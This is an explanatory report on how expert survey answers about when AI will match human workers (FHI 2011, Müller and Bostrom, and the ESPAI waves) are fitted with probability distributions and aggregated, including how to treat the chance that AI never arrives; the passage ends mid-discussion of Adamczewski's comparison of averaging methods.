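# Turning Expert Surveys into Probability Distributions for the Arrival of AI, with and without the Possibility That It Never Arrives

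## What timeline surveys ask and what a distribution over dates is

An AI timeline survey asks researchers when they expect machines to match or outdo people at most or all human work. Such surveys go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Fewer than a third expected a computing system with adult human intelligence by 1992, nearly a third said 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer, according to *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of twelve such polls by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace.

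Michie and several later pollsters asked for a date, which is hard to interpret. Someone who answers "2050" may mean the most likely year, the year by which she thinks AI has an even chance of having arrived, or a year she considers safely late. Since about 2009, most of the better-known surveys have also asked for probabilities. Each participant gives a few pairs of a year and a probability, usually three. Three pairs don't determine a full probability distribution over dates, so analysts have to fill in the rest, first for each respondent and then for the group. The result depends on how they do this and on how they treat respondents who doubt that AI will ever arrive.

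### Three points from a 2011 poll

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford polled the participants of its conference on machine intelligence and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. They asked participants to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress" and to give the years by which they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to the development of such a machine. Respondents could also answer "never".

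The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

Suppose for the moment that one person gave all three of those answers. Her beliefs about the date form a cumulative distribution function, or CDF: the curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Such a curve can stay level or rise but never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Hers has a height of 10% at 2028, 50% at 2050 and 90% at 2150. Each of these years is a quantile, the year by which the probability reaches a stated level, and the 50% quantile is the median. (The word does double duty in this literature. It can mean the middle of one person's curve or the middle answer in a group, and the 2050 of the FHI poll is both: the middle answer to a question about the middle of each respondent's curve.)

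Subtracting each height from the next gives the probability that the machine arrives between those two dates. There is a 40% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2050, or about 1.8 percentage points a year. There is another 40% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2150, but spread over a century, that is only 0.4 points a year. The distribution is lopsided, with a long stretch of late dates called the right tail. The last 10% covers both dates after 2150 and the possibility that the machine never arrives, and the three answers don't determine how to divide it.

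The actual respondents disagreed most about this late stretch. The middle half of the answers ran from 2020 to 2030 for the 10% date, from 2040 to 2080 for the 50% date, and from 2100 to 2250 for the 90% date, with one answer as late as the year 10,000. This spread between people differs from the spread within one person's curve, because a group could agree on all three years while every member remained very unsure when AI will arrive.

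Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal polling of a self-selected group and warned of its limited reliability. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) suggests that the dates skew early, because people who attend a conference on the impact of AI probably expect AI sooner than equally expert people who don't attend. The poll is useful here mainly because its question is clear and it left room for "never".

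### Why anyone wants the whole curve

The simplest reason to turn the answers into a distribution is to get probabilities for other years. From the three points alone, we know only that the probability is between 10% and 50% for 2040 and between 50% and 90% for 2100. Joining the points with straight lines would give 32% for 2040 and 70% for 2100. A smooth curve that climbs quickly after 2050 and then flattens would also fit the respondent's answers, but would give more than 70% for 2100.

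Surveys are hard to compare for the same reason, since they do not all ask about the same points. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and collaborators have run since 2016. In its fixed-probabilities format, which FHI also used, respondents are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and name a year for each. In its fixed-years format, they are given dates and name a probability for each. For the main question in the 2023 wave, those dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If one person gives a 30% chance within 20 years and another gives a 50% chance by 2050, we cannot tell whether they hold the same view or quite different ones until we have a curve for each of them.

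Pooling the responses also requires a curve for each respondent. To average the probabilities for 2060, an analyst needs one from every respondent, including those who never mentioned that year. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that can take a long right tail, to each person's three pairs, then averages the fitted curves year by year.

A full curve also guards against reading too much into a single date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range as the short summary, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The middle 60% of the probability spans 55 years, which the median year alone would not show.

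### Dates outright, and dates if it comes at all

A host has invited a friend to dinner and thinks there is an 80% chance that she will come. If she does, he thinks there is a 50% chance that she will arrive by eight and a 90% chance that she will arrive by nine. The overall chance that she will arrive by eight is therefore 80% of 50%, or 40%. By nine it is 72%, and it does not exceed 80% at any later time.

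If he is asked, "If she comes, by when is it even odds that she is here?", he answers eight o'clock. If he is asked only, "By when is it even odds that she is here?", he gives a later time, because his answer now has to allow for the chance that she stays at home. He thinks that she will probably come, but he is less than 90% sure of it, so if someone asks by when he is 90% sure of seeing her, the right answer is "never".

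The same distinction applies to AI, and it needs three symbols:

- G(t) is the unconditional curve: the probability that AI has arrived by year t, with the chance that it never arrives left in.
- F(t) is the conditional curve: the probability that AI has arrived by year t, supposing that it arrives at some time.
- π is the probability that AI ever arrives, so 1 − π is the probability of never.

They are related by

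G(t) = π × F(t).

By the multiplication rule, the probability that AI arrives by year t is G(t) = πF(t), where π is the probability that it ever arrives and F(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t given that it ever does. As t increases, F rises to 1 and G levels off at π. If π is 1, the two curves are the same. If π is less than 1, every quantile of F comes earlier than the corresponding quantile of G, and G has no quantiles for levels above π.

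The FHI question asked for points on G. A respondent who gave human-level AI an 80% chance of ever arriving could name a year for 10% and a year for 50%, but had to write "never" for 90%. A few of the 35 respondents gave answers of this kind. ESPAI also asks for the probability that the milestone is reached, without assuming that it ever will be. But a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so the usual fit in effect sets π to 1 for everyone. This hardly matters for a respondent who is nearly certain that AI will arrive, but for one with serious doubts, the fit turns "perhaps never" into "perhaps very late", and the years in the upper part of her curve then mean little.

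G gives the chance that AI exists by a certain date, such as 2060, while F is the curve for estimating how long there is to prepare, assuming AI eventually arrives. No large survey asks for F directly.

### The main surveys

After FHI's 2011 poll, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, including attendees of two conferences and a set of leading AI researchers. ESPAI surveyed a much larger and more uniform population, researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with the 2016 wave. AI Impacts ran a further wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This report takes that wave's headline years from *Nem csak a techcégek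 lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

ESPAI asks each respondent about one of two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones concern feasibility, not adoption.

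| Survey | Sample | What counts as arrival | Format | Headline years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, January 2011 (history) | 35 | Machines can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | Fixed probabilities | 10%: 2028; 50%: 2050; 90%: 2150 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (history) | 170, in four groups | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical human | Fixed probabilities | 50%: 2040 to 2050, by group | AI Impacts |
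| ESPAI 2016 (history) | 352 | HLMI or FAOL | Both | 50%: HLMI 2061, FAOL 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI 2022 (history) | 738 | HLMI or FAOL | Both | 50%: HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI or FAOL | Both | 50%: HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI or FAOL | Both | 50%: HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098 | Portfolio |

Fewer people answered for each date than took part in the survey. In 2023, for instance, the HLMI year is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL year on 774. The 2022 HLMI year is also reported as 2059, for example in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first report on that wave.

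The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five by the end of 2024. Measured from the date of each survey, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the passage of time, and the other 19 come from the forecast date moving earlier. The FAOL date moved less steadily, going 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.

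The jump between 2022 and 2023 looks like a real shift in opinion. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions have stayed almost entirely identical from wave to wave, so new wording is unlikely to have caused it. The 2023 wave drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added venues held similar views to the rest. They also found that the change was statistically significant for both milestones among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL). The larger sample narrowed the confidence interval around the average curve, but this does not show that researchers agreed more with one another.

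The shift to 2042 is less well supported. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Grace advises treating all such forecasts as rough estimates.

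The surveys in the table differ too much to be read as one trend. ESPAI defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do. The machine must perform "every task" rather than "most professions", and must also do so more cheaply than people, which alone should push the dates later. The earlier polls also leaned towards people particularly interested in general AI, which should have pulled their dates earlier. No one can separate the two effects using these figures.

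Even the 50% years were calculated in two ways. Those for 2011 and 2012–13 are medians of respondents' own answers, while those for ESPAI are the years when the average of the fitted curves crosses 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 wave, reports median answers for FAOL of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Counted from 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance is 2116, whereas the combined curve for the same wave gives 2136. Part of that 20-year difference may come from the respondents who answered in the fixed-years format, since they are included in the combined curve but named no years of their own. The rest comes from the fitting and averaging.

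## Fitting a curve to one set of answers

An analyst turns one respondent's three answers into a curve in four steps. First, the analyst chooses a family of curves, which is a formula with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Second, they choose a measure of misfit, or loss function, which scores how far a curve lies from the answers. Third, they find the parameters that minimize the misfit. Fourth, they check how far the resulting curve still lies from each answer. For now, we assume the respondent is certain that AI will eventually arrive, so π is 1 and the curves G and F are the same.

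Most of the guesswork is in choosing the family of curves. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) considers an expert who gives only her median and quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). Infinitely many curves fit those answers, and their tails differ widely. Asking more questions helps less than one might hope, because people don't state percentages precisely. If each stated percentage could be off by 2.5 points in either direction, practically any symmetric curve with a single peak would still fit.

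Analysts seldom try more than one family of distributions. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of work on clinical trials, found only one publication that reported comparing several. When a family fitted badly, researchers often seem to have kept it because it was mathematically convenient.

### Fitting two points and checking the third

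A family with two parameters can usually pass exactly through two points, which leaves the third as a test. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has two: its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. Take again the imaginary respondent who gave all three FHI medians, 2028, 2050 and 2150. The median of a normal distribution equals its mean, so μ is 2050. Its 10% quantile always lies 1.2816 standard deviations below the mean, so

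σ = (2050 − 2028) / 1.2816 = 22 / 1.2816 ≈ 17 years.

The curve is symmetric, so it reaches 90% 22 years after the mean, in 2072. The respondent said 2150.

The fitted curve misses the respondent's 90% date, 2150, by 78 years. It gives almost exactly 100% by 2150, only about 10 percentage points above her answer, but that leaves about a three-in-a-billion chance of a later date, where she left one in ten. The curve also gives about a 1% chance to dates before the poll took place.

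The symmetry causes the trouble, because nobody asked her about it. The clinical-trials review warns of a related problem, which is that experts who mostly saw normal distributions in their training may think they have to give a symmetric answer.

A log-normal distribution avoids both faults. It applies the normal curve to the logarithm of the waiting time, counted here from 2011, so it gives no probability to earlier dates and has a longer right tail. The three answers become waits of 17, 39 and 139 years. In a log-normal, the ratio of the 90% wait to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10% wait. Here that ratio is 39/17, or about 2.29, so the 90% wait is 39 × 2.29, or roughly 89 years, which ends near 2100. That is much closer to the survey's answer of 2150, but still 50 years too early.

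A log-normal has too long a tail to fit the median answers for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI. In the survey's fixed-probabilities format, those answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for a 50% chance and 50 for a 90% chance, according to AI Impacts. A log-normal through the first two points reaches 90% at 80 years, 30 years later than the median answer.

The Weibull distribution, a family that engineers use for the lifetimes of components, does far better on these answers. Its CDF is

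F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ stretches the curve along the time axis and k sets its shape. Two points determine both parameters without any search:

k = ln[ln(0.5) / ln(0.9)] / ln(20/5) ≈ 1.36, and λ ≈ 26.2 years.

The curve reaches 90% at λ × (ln 10)^(1/k), or about 48 years, compared with 50 in the survey. The table gives the same calculation for both sets of answers and adds the gamma distribution, which the AI surveys use. Each curve passes exactly through the 10% and 50% points.

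| Family | 90% date, FHI 2011 | 90% wait, ESPAI 2023 (HLMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2072 | 35 years |
| Weibull | 2077 | 48 years |
| Gamma | 2086 | 53 years |
| Log-normal | 2100 | 80 years |
| Median answer | 2150 | 50 years |

No distribution family comes close in both columns. The Weibull is off by two years for ESPAI and by 73 years for FHI, so a good match on one set of answers is weak evidence that a family fits well in general. Both columns also use group medians, which are smoother than most individual answers.

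### The gamma curve in the AI surveys

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* did for the 2016 wave. Its CDF is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx.

The parameter k sets the shape and θ the scale, while Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When k is a whole number, the formula gives the distribution of the total time needed for k successive steps, each with a constant chance of completion per unit of time and an average length of θ. One could defend it as a rough model of research that needs several breakthroughs in turn. But Tom Adamczewski, in his 2024 analysis for AI Impacts, points out that the earlier ESPAI analyses gave no justification for the choice, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions. He would accept overriding someone's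 answers on theoretical grounds. For instance, if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, a normal distribution might be right even where their answers don't fit one.

Before fitting curves to the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues removed answers in which 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, because a CDF can never decrease. Some participants also wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the team changed "2033" to 10.

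The fit itself uses least squares. Let pᵢ be the probability in the respondent's i-th answer and p̂ᵢ the height of the curve at the same date. The misfit is the sum of the squared differences:

L_MSE = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)².

MSE stands for mean squared error. Dividing the sum by three gives the mean and doesn't change which curve fits best. A computer adjusts k and θ until it can't lower the sum further. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which analyses a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, fits the same family of curves with the same measure of error, using a standard optimisation routine in the statistical language R.

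Two parameters generally can't match three points, because three points impose three equations on two unknowns. In the gamma family, θ only stretches the time axis, so k alone determines the ratios between waits. If the median wait is 4 times the 10% wait, as in the ESPAI medians, the 90% wait must be about 2.6 times the median. The survey's ratio is 2.5, so the gamma happens to fit well. For the FHI medians, the first ratio is 2.29 and the second is 3.56. No value of k can produce both, since a first ratio of 2.29 requires a second of about 1.9.

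This problem is older than the AI surveys. Hadlock's *Quantile-parameterized methods for quantifying uncertainty in decision analysis* describes the common practice of asking an expert for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a quantity, such as the oil in an undeveloped field, and then fitting a log-normal or another well-known family. The fitted curve often misses the expert's points. Finding the best fit can also be a non-convex problem, which means that the misfit may have several low points and a computer may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

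### Squared error and log loss

The curve can't pass through every point, so the choice of loss function determines where it misses. Adamczewski examined gamma fits to answers in the fixed-probabilities format, ranked from best to worst. The median fit was acceptable. In roughly the worst 15%, the curve tended to pass close to two of the points and far from the third, even though a compromise among all three was available. The point it missed was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point.

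One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave just over 99.98% for the same period. This raised the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1, a factor of 777.

This pattern follows from the squared-error formula. The curve can't rise above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer can add at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the squared error. Undershooting a 10% answer can also add at most 0.01, while a miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. When the curve can't fit all three points, the lowest total error often comes from fitting the middle point and one end, and letting the curve approach 0% or 100% at the other end, where the miss adds at most 0.01.

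Adamczewski recommends log loss, also known as cross-entropy, instead:

L_log = −Σᵢ [pᵢ log(p̂ᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)].

Log loss treats each answer as a forecast with two outcomes, arrival by that date or no arrival by then. If the respondent said 90%, the penalty grows without limit as the curve's probability for that date, p̂, approaches 100%, because of the log(1 − p̂) term. The curve in the 777-fold case has about 4 times the squared error of a curve that gives 95% at that date. Its log loss, measured above the minimum that a perfect match would reach, is about 27 times as large.

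A milder case is fitting a log-normal to all three FHI medians at once. Least squares gives probabilities of 13% by 2028, 47% by 2050 and 94% by 2150, and the curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% in 2026, 2052 and 2125. Log loss gives probabilities of 13%, 45% and 92% by the same years, with 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2026, 2055 and 2138. Compared with the least-squares curve, the log-loss curve's 50% date is three years further from the respondent's, but its 90% date is 13 years closer.

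Adamczewski's refits of the survey data with log loss didn't stray far from the end points, although for most respondents log loss and squared error gave similar curves. The case for log loss is strong where squared error produces odds hundreds of times too high. If a respondent answers 90% and the fitted curve gives 99.98%, the gap is too large to put down to vagueness in the answer. The choice matters much less when the two fits differ by a percentage point or two, which is well within the imprecision of the answers. Neither loss function removes the underlying constraint that a gamma curve has only two parameters.

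### Curves that pass through all three points

The obvious remedy is a more flexible family. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review families built for this purpose. Most start from the quantile function Q(u), the inverse of the CDF, which takes a probability u and returns the date at which the CDF reaches u. The expert's answers then determine the parameters directly.

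Adamczewski built his own version from interpolation theory, the mathematics of drawing smooth curves through given points. His "flexible distributions" pass through three or more points, and the user can set a lower bound, an upper bound or both. The method is proprietary and so harder for others to examine, but he has published the fitted curves for the survey.

The metalog is a public alternative, which Tom Keelin introduced in 2016. It starts from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, and adds terms that skew and reshape it. With three terms the quantile function is

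Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ ln(u/(1−u)) + a₃ (u − 0.5) ln(u/(1−u)).

Each answer gives one linear equation in a₁, a₂ and a₃, so solving for them takes a few lines of arithmetic. With ten to fifteen terms, the metalog can approximate almost any shape.

The solution isn't always a valid distribution. For some answers, Q(u) falls over part of its range, so a higher probability would correspond to an earlier date. With 10%, 50% and 90% answers, the three-term version is valid only if the longer of the two gaps between dates is less than about five times the shorter. The FHI medians have gaps of 22 and 100 years, a ratio of 4.5, so they just meet this condition. Answers of 10, 20 and 100 years, with gaps of 10 and 80, do not. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the waits makes this case valid and also rules out dates before the survey, but answers of 19, 20 and 100 years would still fail. With more terms,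 the conditions become more complicated. Perepolkin and colleagues note that an analyst may have to approximate some of the quantiles.

Christopher Hadlock and his co-author Bickel solved this problem for symmetric sets of quantiles. Their *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2017) match any low, middle and high quantile placed evenly around the median, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, once the expert has supplied bounds on the possible values. For a waiting time with a lower bound of zero and no upper bound, the quantile function is

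Q(u) = θ exp(λ sinh[asinh(δz) + asinh(δγ)]),

where z is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at u, sinh is the hyperbolic sine and asinh its inverse. The authors give explicit formulas for θ, λ, δ and γ in terms of the three answers, so there is no search and no misfit to minimise. For the FHI medians, θ is 17, λ about 1.07, δ about 0.60 and γ about 1.28, and the curve passes through 17, 39 and 139 years exactly. If the two ratios between successive waits are equal, the family reduces to the log-normal.

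Adamczewski writes in a footnote that he knows of no three-parameter family that can match three arbitrary points. He experimented with the generalised gamma, which has three parameters, and concluded that it can't. The Johnson system can do this for respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, because their three answers determine the whole curve once the lower bound is fixed at the survey date. It doesn't directly cover the fixed-years format, because those respondents may give probabilities that aren't evenly placed around the median, such as 10%, 30% and 50%.

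A simpler family does cover them. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses the shifted log-logistic distribution for an expert's three quantiles. Its quantile function is

Q(p) = μ + (σ/γ) [(p/(1−p))^γ − 1],

where μ is the median, σ sets the scale and γ the skew. With 10%, 50% and 90% answers, the later gap divided by the earlier gap equals 9^γ, so γ follows at once. For any other three probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%, the ratio of the gaps runs continuously from zero to infinity as γ goes from very negative to very positive. Some value of γ therefore always fits, and μ and σ then put the curve in the right place. So at least one three-parameter family has the property that Adamczewski describes.

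The shifted log-logistic has a practical drawback, though. When the later gap is longer, the curve has a lower bound set by the answers. For the FHI medians, the bound falls in late 2021, so the curve gives arrival before then no chance, though the respondent never said so. For the ESPAI medians, it falls ten years before the survey, and the curve puts about a 3% chance on AI having already arrived. Myerson's generalised log-normal, an older three-quantile family in the same review, has the same bounds. Many ESPAI respondents also gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and the argument above doesn't apply to those answers.

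Other researchers have started to move away from using a single fixed family of distributions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experience. It used a sequential procedure to find a continuous distribution that accurately matched each respondent's stated years and probabilities.

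### How much the choice of curve matters

The choice of distribution and loss function has very little effect on the combined ESPAI curve. When Adamczewski replaced squared error with log loss, the curve hardly changed, and when he replaced the gamma with his flexible distributions, it changed barely more. He also tried the Weibull and the generalised gamma, each with both loss functions, and none of these combinations changed the curve much.

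He finds this somewhat surprising because the bad fits err in systematic ways, and he says he doesn't fully understand it. Part of the explanation is that most of the individual fits are acceptable. The ceiling that makes squared error a poor guide to one person's beliefs probably helps too. If the fits for 15% of respondents all pushed a 90% answer up to 100%, and all those errors fell in the same year, the average probability for that year would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. In reality, the errors fall in different years, and those at the 10% end lower the average.

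With one respondent, this averaging doesn't happen. The four curves below all pass exactly through the same three answers, so they fit equally well under any loss function, but they reach a probability of 99% at different times.

| Curve through all three answers | 99% date, FHI 2011 | 99% wait, ESPAI 2023 (HLMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's generalised log-normal | 2462 | 96 years |
| Johnson, lower bound at the survey date | 2491 | 85 years |
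| Metalog on the logarithms of the waits | 2628 | 122 years |
| Shifted log-logistic | 2691 | 118 years |

The FHI dates span more than two centuries, and the respondent's answers do not favour any one of them. The structure of each distribution family determines its date. For example, the Johnson system with only a lower bound always has a log-normal tail. *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* adds a separate parameter so that an analyst can make the tail heavier while still matching the three answers.

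Setting that parameter sensibly requires asking the respondent another question. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking for another quantile beyond the original three and moving to a heavier-tailed family if the answer lies further out than the curve implies. ESPAI has no such step, and its participants typed numbers into text fields without seeing the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers.

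Fitted curves can differ much closer to the middle of the distribution when the answers stop early. In the 2023 fixed-years format, the median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Those answers don't specify when the probability reaches 50%. A Weibull curve through the last two points puts the 50% point 142 years away, while a log-normal curve through the same points puts it 229 years away. Both curves are within one percentage point of the answer at 10 years.

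## Combining many respondents into one curve

An analyst with hundreds of respondents can fit a single curve to the group's median answers for 10%, 50% and 90%, or fit a curve to each respondent and then combine the curves. Fitting the medians is quicker, but it only works if everyone answered in the same format. The 2023 ESPAI used two formats, and their median answers conflict. For the probability of HLMI within 20 years, Adamczewski lists a median of 30% in the fixed-years format and 50% in the fixed-probabilities format. No curve passes through both points, so analysts who pool the formats have to combine individual curves.

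### Three invented respondents

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI. Ana answers 5, 15 and 45 years, Ben 10, 30 and 90, and Chloe 100, 300 and 900. The curve

F(t) = t² / (t² + m²),

where m is the respondent's own 50% answer, passes exactly through all three answers for each of them. Any differences below therefore come from the combining and not from the fitting.

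Ana's curve gives an 80% probability that AI arrives within 30 years, Ben's gives 50% and Chloe's gives 1%. The mean of these probabilities is 44%, and the median is 50%. Repeating either calculation for every year produces a combined curve. Statisticians call this vertical aggregation because it combines the heights of the curves at each date on a graph.

Horizontal aggregation takes a fixed probability and combines the years at which each respondent's curve reaches it. The three respondents give AI a 50% chance of arriving within 15, 30 and 300 years, so the mean is 115 years. Repeating this for every probability gives a different combined curve, on which the chance of arrival within 30 years is only 6%.

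The geometric mean of odds is another vertical method. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the n-th root for n respondents, and converts the result back to a probability. For arrival within 30 years, the three respondents' odds are 4, 1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.04, the cube root of that is 0.34, and the combined probability is 25%.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
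|---|---|---|---|
| One curve through the median answers | 10 years | 30 years | 90 years |
| Median of the three curves | 10 years | 30 years | 90 years |
| Mean of probabilities | 8 years | 38 years | 464 years |
| Mean of years | 38 years | 115 years | 345 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17 years | 51 years | 154 years |

The same nine answers put the 50% date anywhere from 30 to 115 years away, and the 90% date anywhere from 90 to 464.

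The top two rows agree because Ben is always in the middle. They would differ somewhat if the respondents' order changed from one point to another. If each person's curve passes through that person's answers, the median curve passes through the group's median answers, but it can take a different path between and beyond them. Gamma fits often miss one of the three points, which adds a further difference.

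### What happens in the tails

When an analyst averages probabilities, the respondents who expect AI soonest largely determine the early part of the curve, and the most sceptical largely determine the late part. After eight years, Ana's curve is at 22%, Ben's at 7% and Chloe's near zero, so Ana's answers account for most of the combined 10%. After 464 years, Ana's and Ben's curves are both above 99%, but Chloe's is still at 71%, so the combined curve has only just reached 90%. In general, if a fifth of respondents give almost no chance of arrival by some year, the mean for that year can't be much above 80%, however confident the others are.

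Averaging years has a worse problem with late dates, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median was 50 years and the mean about 457,000. Among 400 respondents, a single answer of 300 million years raises the mean by 750,000 years, and an answer of "never" would make it infinite.

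The median avoids this problem, since Chloe could change her 300 years to 300 million without moving it. But it can hide disagreement completely. If three people are certain that AI will arrive in 2035, 2050 and 2100 respectively, the median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in 2050. The mean curve rises by about 33 percentage points at each date, which describes the group much better.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme probabilities than the ordinary mean does. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary mean barely changes between the pairs, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether this greater sensitivity is desirable depends on whether the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure or was merely overconfident.

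In the AI surveys, the method fails for a simpler reason, which is that many answers are exactly 0% or 100%. At least half of the fixed-years group, for example, gave FAOL a chance of exactly 0% within ten years. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the combined probability to 100%. If both occur for the same year, the result is undefined.

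Fitted curves also produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, because computers round extreme values. A computer can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Rounding can therefore turn a very confident forecast of arrival into a certainty while leaving an equally confident forecast against it unchanged.

One fix is to winsorize the answers, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. The result then depends very heavily on the cutoff, so Adamczewski doesn't use this method for a headline figure. He found that, for both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with cutoffs near 10% and 90%. By that comparison, the ordinary mean heavily discounts extreme forecasts, even though the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

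He also considered the geometric mean of years, which reduces the influence of huge values, but ran into similar numerical and conceptual problems. That left the mean of probabilities and the median.

### Why the median is the same in both directions

Adamczewski chose the median partly because it seems to give the same curve whether one combines respondents' probabilities or their years. He thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof, though there is a short one for an odd number of respondents.

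Suppose each of 2k + 1 respondents has a continuous curve that rises throughout. For any probability p, let t be the median of the years at which the curves reach p.

1. Since the number of respondents is odd, t is one person's own year for p. That person's curve has a height of exactly p at t.
2. At least k of the others reach p at t or earlier, so their curves have a height of p or more at t.
3. The remaining k reach p at t or later, so their curves have a height of p or less at t.

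The median probability at year t is therefore p. Taking the median of the years gives the same point as taking the median of the probabilities, and because this holds for any probability p, the two methods give the same curve.

With an even number of respondents, the median is usually defined as the average of the two middle values, so combining probabilities and combining years can give different curves. For Ben and Chloe alone, the median is the mean, and the 50% date is 95 years away if we combine their probabilities but 165 years away if we combine their years. In a survey of hundreds, the two middle values are usually so close that the difference hardly matters.

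*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that the two medians agree under certain conditions. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) proved a more general version for an odd number of distributions, in which the analyst takes the median along a line at any angle between vertical and horizontal.

The property removes one arbitrary choice, but it is a weak reason to prefer the median because it is not evidence that the resulting curve is a better forecast.

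### The 2023 survey with a different average

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities. Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median, replaces the gamma fits with his flexible distributions, and also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one pool. His comparison gives these years:

| Combined curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
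| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median of 2110 is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The FAOL date of 2843 shows how sceptics determine the upper part of a mean curve. By 2500, most individual curves are close to 100%, but a substantial minority are still far lower and keep the average down. The 2843 date therefore doesn't represent a date that AI researchers have in mind.

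The bottom row differs from the others in both the averaging method and the pool of answers, so the change can't all be attributed to the median. We can roughly separate the two effects using the published figures. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers, which were fewer, so if he had kept the mean of probabilities, the merged curve would have been halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves.

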